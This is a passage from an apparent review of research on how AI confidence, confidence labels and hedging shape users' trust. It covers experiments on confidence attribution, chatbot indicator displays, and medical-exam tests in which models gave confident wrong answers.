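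People also infer confidence from how someone behaves. *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026) reports seven preregistered experiments on this, with 52 to 113 participants each. In most of them, participants watched an agent choose which of two patches of visual noise contained a faint striped pattern, then rated how confident the agent seemed.

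In the first experiment, participants rated the agent as more confident when it chose faster and when it was right. They also rated a "robot" as more confident than another person (54.2 versus 45.7 on average), although the researchers had generated both agents' choices and response times in the same way. The difference also appeared when the agents compared the populations of two countries, but it wasn't statistically significant when the agents identified emotions in faces. In a separate experiment, participants were more willing to change their choice on the advice of a "computer algorithm" than on a person's advice.

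The last experiment tested whether beliefs about competence cause this effect. Participants first watched two algorithms, one right 79% of the time and the other 54%. Both were then right about 65% of the time, but participants still rated the one that had been more accurate as more confident.

None of the agents wrote any text, so the results apply only indirectly to language models. They do suggest how a good record could mislead users. Someone who has seen an assistant answer many common questions correctly may assume it is just as sure about an obscure one, even if its wording doesn't indicate how certain it is.

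### Confidence labels and sources

Developers could display a confidence rating next to each answer instead of relying on its wording to convey confidence. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, tested such displays with 5,151 American users of generative AI. Each person saw a chatbot answer one gardening, maths or medical question, either correctly or incorrectly. Some saw no indicator, while others saw a label reading high or low confidence, a percentage (85% or 30%), icons for the sources, or the icons with a sentence such as "Plant experts agree on this approach".

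Participants rated the answer's accuracy and their trust in the chatbot, then rated their trust again after learning whether the answer was right. The indicators had a small effect on the first ratings and none on the second. People were sceptical of the medical answers whichever indicator they saw.

Unsurprisingly, a label stops mattering once people know whether the answer is right. In ordinary use they often never find out, so the first ratings are more relevant, and the effects on those were small. The experiment also measured opinions about a single example, which may not predict whether people would check an answer or act on it.

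The researchers' interviews with eight users suggest one reason a percentage may not help much. Some took it as the probability that the answer was right, while others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. Several switched between meanings. This could matter a great deal when the answer is a dose of medicine. At 85% confidence, the first reading implies a 15% chance that the dose is wrong, but someone who thinks the answer is "85% accurate" may assume the dose is roughly right. One participant thought high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to.

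Warren and colleagues also surveyed 1,000 American users. For health and medical advice, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot wasn't confident. Yet asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was one of the least common ways they checked its answers. Better-calibrated percentages will therefore do little for most users unless assistants show them, or hedge, without being asked.

### Medical questions without the right answer

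A confident error could be dangerous in medicine. *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams. Each model chose an option and stated its confidence. The first test added warnings to the questions, such as a note that some clinical details might be incomplete. A separate test replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer".

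The table shows the results without warnings and with the correct option removed. High-confidence errors are wrong answers given with a stated confidence of at least about 80%, shown as a share of all questions.

| Model | Original questions: accuracy | Original questions: mean confidence | Correct option removed: abstained | Correct option removed: mean confidence | Correct option removed: high-confidence errors |
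|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.8% | 80.9% | 19.2% | 69.1% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 90.9% | 38.2% | 86.3% | 42.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.6% | 90.1% | 36.8% | 87.1% | 42.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 49.8% | 98.7% | 23.8% | 99.8% | 76.0% |

The fifth model, Llama 3 8B, is missing from the table because the paper reports more high-confidence errors for it (82.8%) than errors of any kind (79.8%).

GPT-5 abstained half as often as GPT-4o but made fewer than half as many high-confidence errors. About 23% of GPT-5's wrong answers were high-confidence, compared with 69% of GPT-4o's.

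Tahermazandarani and colleagues conclude that the warnings didn't meaningfully reduce confidence. This is broadly right, although the strongest warning cut GPT-4o-mini's high-confidence errors from 24.8% to 16.2%. But the researchers hadn't removed any clinical details from the questions, so there was little reason for the models' confidence to fall.

Removing the correct option isn't quite the same as withholding information about a patient. A doctor who recognised the disease would know enough to see that the right answer wasn't listed, and might reasonably object to the abstention option. The test is closer to the "none of the above" questions that Anthropic's base models struggled with in 2022. It shows that the models tested often pick a wrong option when no right one is available. It doesn't show how they would respond to a patient's incomplete history.

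The study measures only how often models make confident errors on exam questions. No patients or clinicians took part, so it provides no evidence of harm to patients. A confident error would injure someone only if a clinician or patient believed it and acted on it before a test result, a colleague or a pharmacist exposed the mistake.

### The costs of hedging

Hedging helps readers if it tracks accuracy. But even hedges that match a model's confidence would mark some correct answers and miss some errors, because the AUROCs that Yona and colleagues review are well below 1. The harm depends on how readers respond. Some probably check a hedged answer, while others ignore it even when it is correct. Warren and colleagues cite an experiment in which highlighting the uncertain parts of a model's output made people less likely to accept wrong answers but more likely to reject correct ones.

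Hedging might also make people trust an assistant less overall, though the eight interviewees didn't expect to lose much trust because of it. They said that low confidence in a correct answer would be confusing but acceptable, while high confidence in a wrong one would seriously damage their trust. One said he would probably stop using AI altogether. These were predictions about imagined situations. The large experiment found no lasting effect of the indicators on trust after participants learned whether the answer was right. Neither result shows whether people would leave a well-calibrated assistant for one that sounds more certain.

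### Laboratory tasks and ordinary use

The evidence on how confidence affects readers is still thin. A 2026 systematic review, *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, found only three studies of how AI systems communicate confidence. These averaged 151 participants, and all used simulated systems.

Ordinary users choose their own questions, often know something about the subject, and can follow up or search for a second source. They also use the same assistant for months and can learn where it makes mistakes. The experiments mostly removed these opportunities, which might make people look more gullible than they are. But participants knew they were in a study and often had to rate each answer, which might make them more careful than someone in a hurry.

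The error rates were also unusually high. The models in the study by Steyvers and colleagues were wrong on 37% to 50% of the questions, and the advice in the film experiments was almost always wrong. If an assistant is right 95% of the time, trusting it is usually sensible, but its users get little practice at spotting errors and may stop checking. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested whether advice that is usually correct would reduce "I don't know" answers as much.
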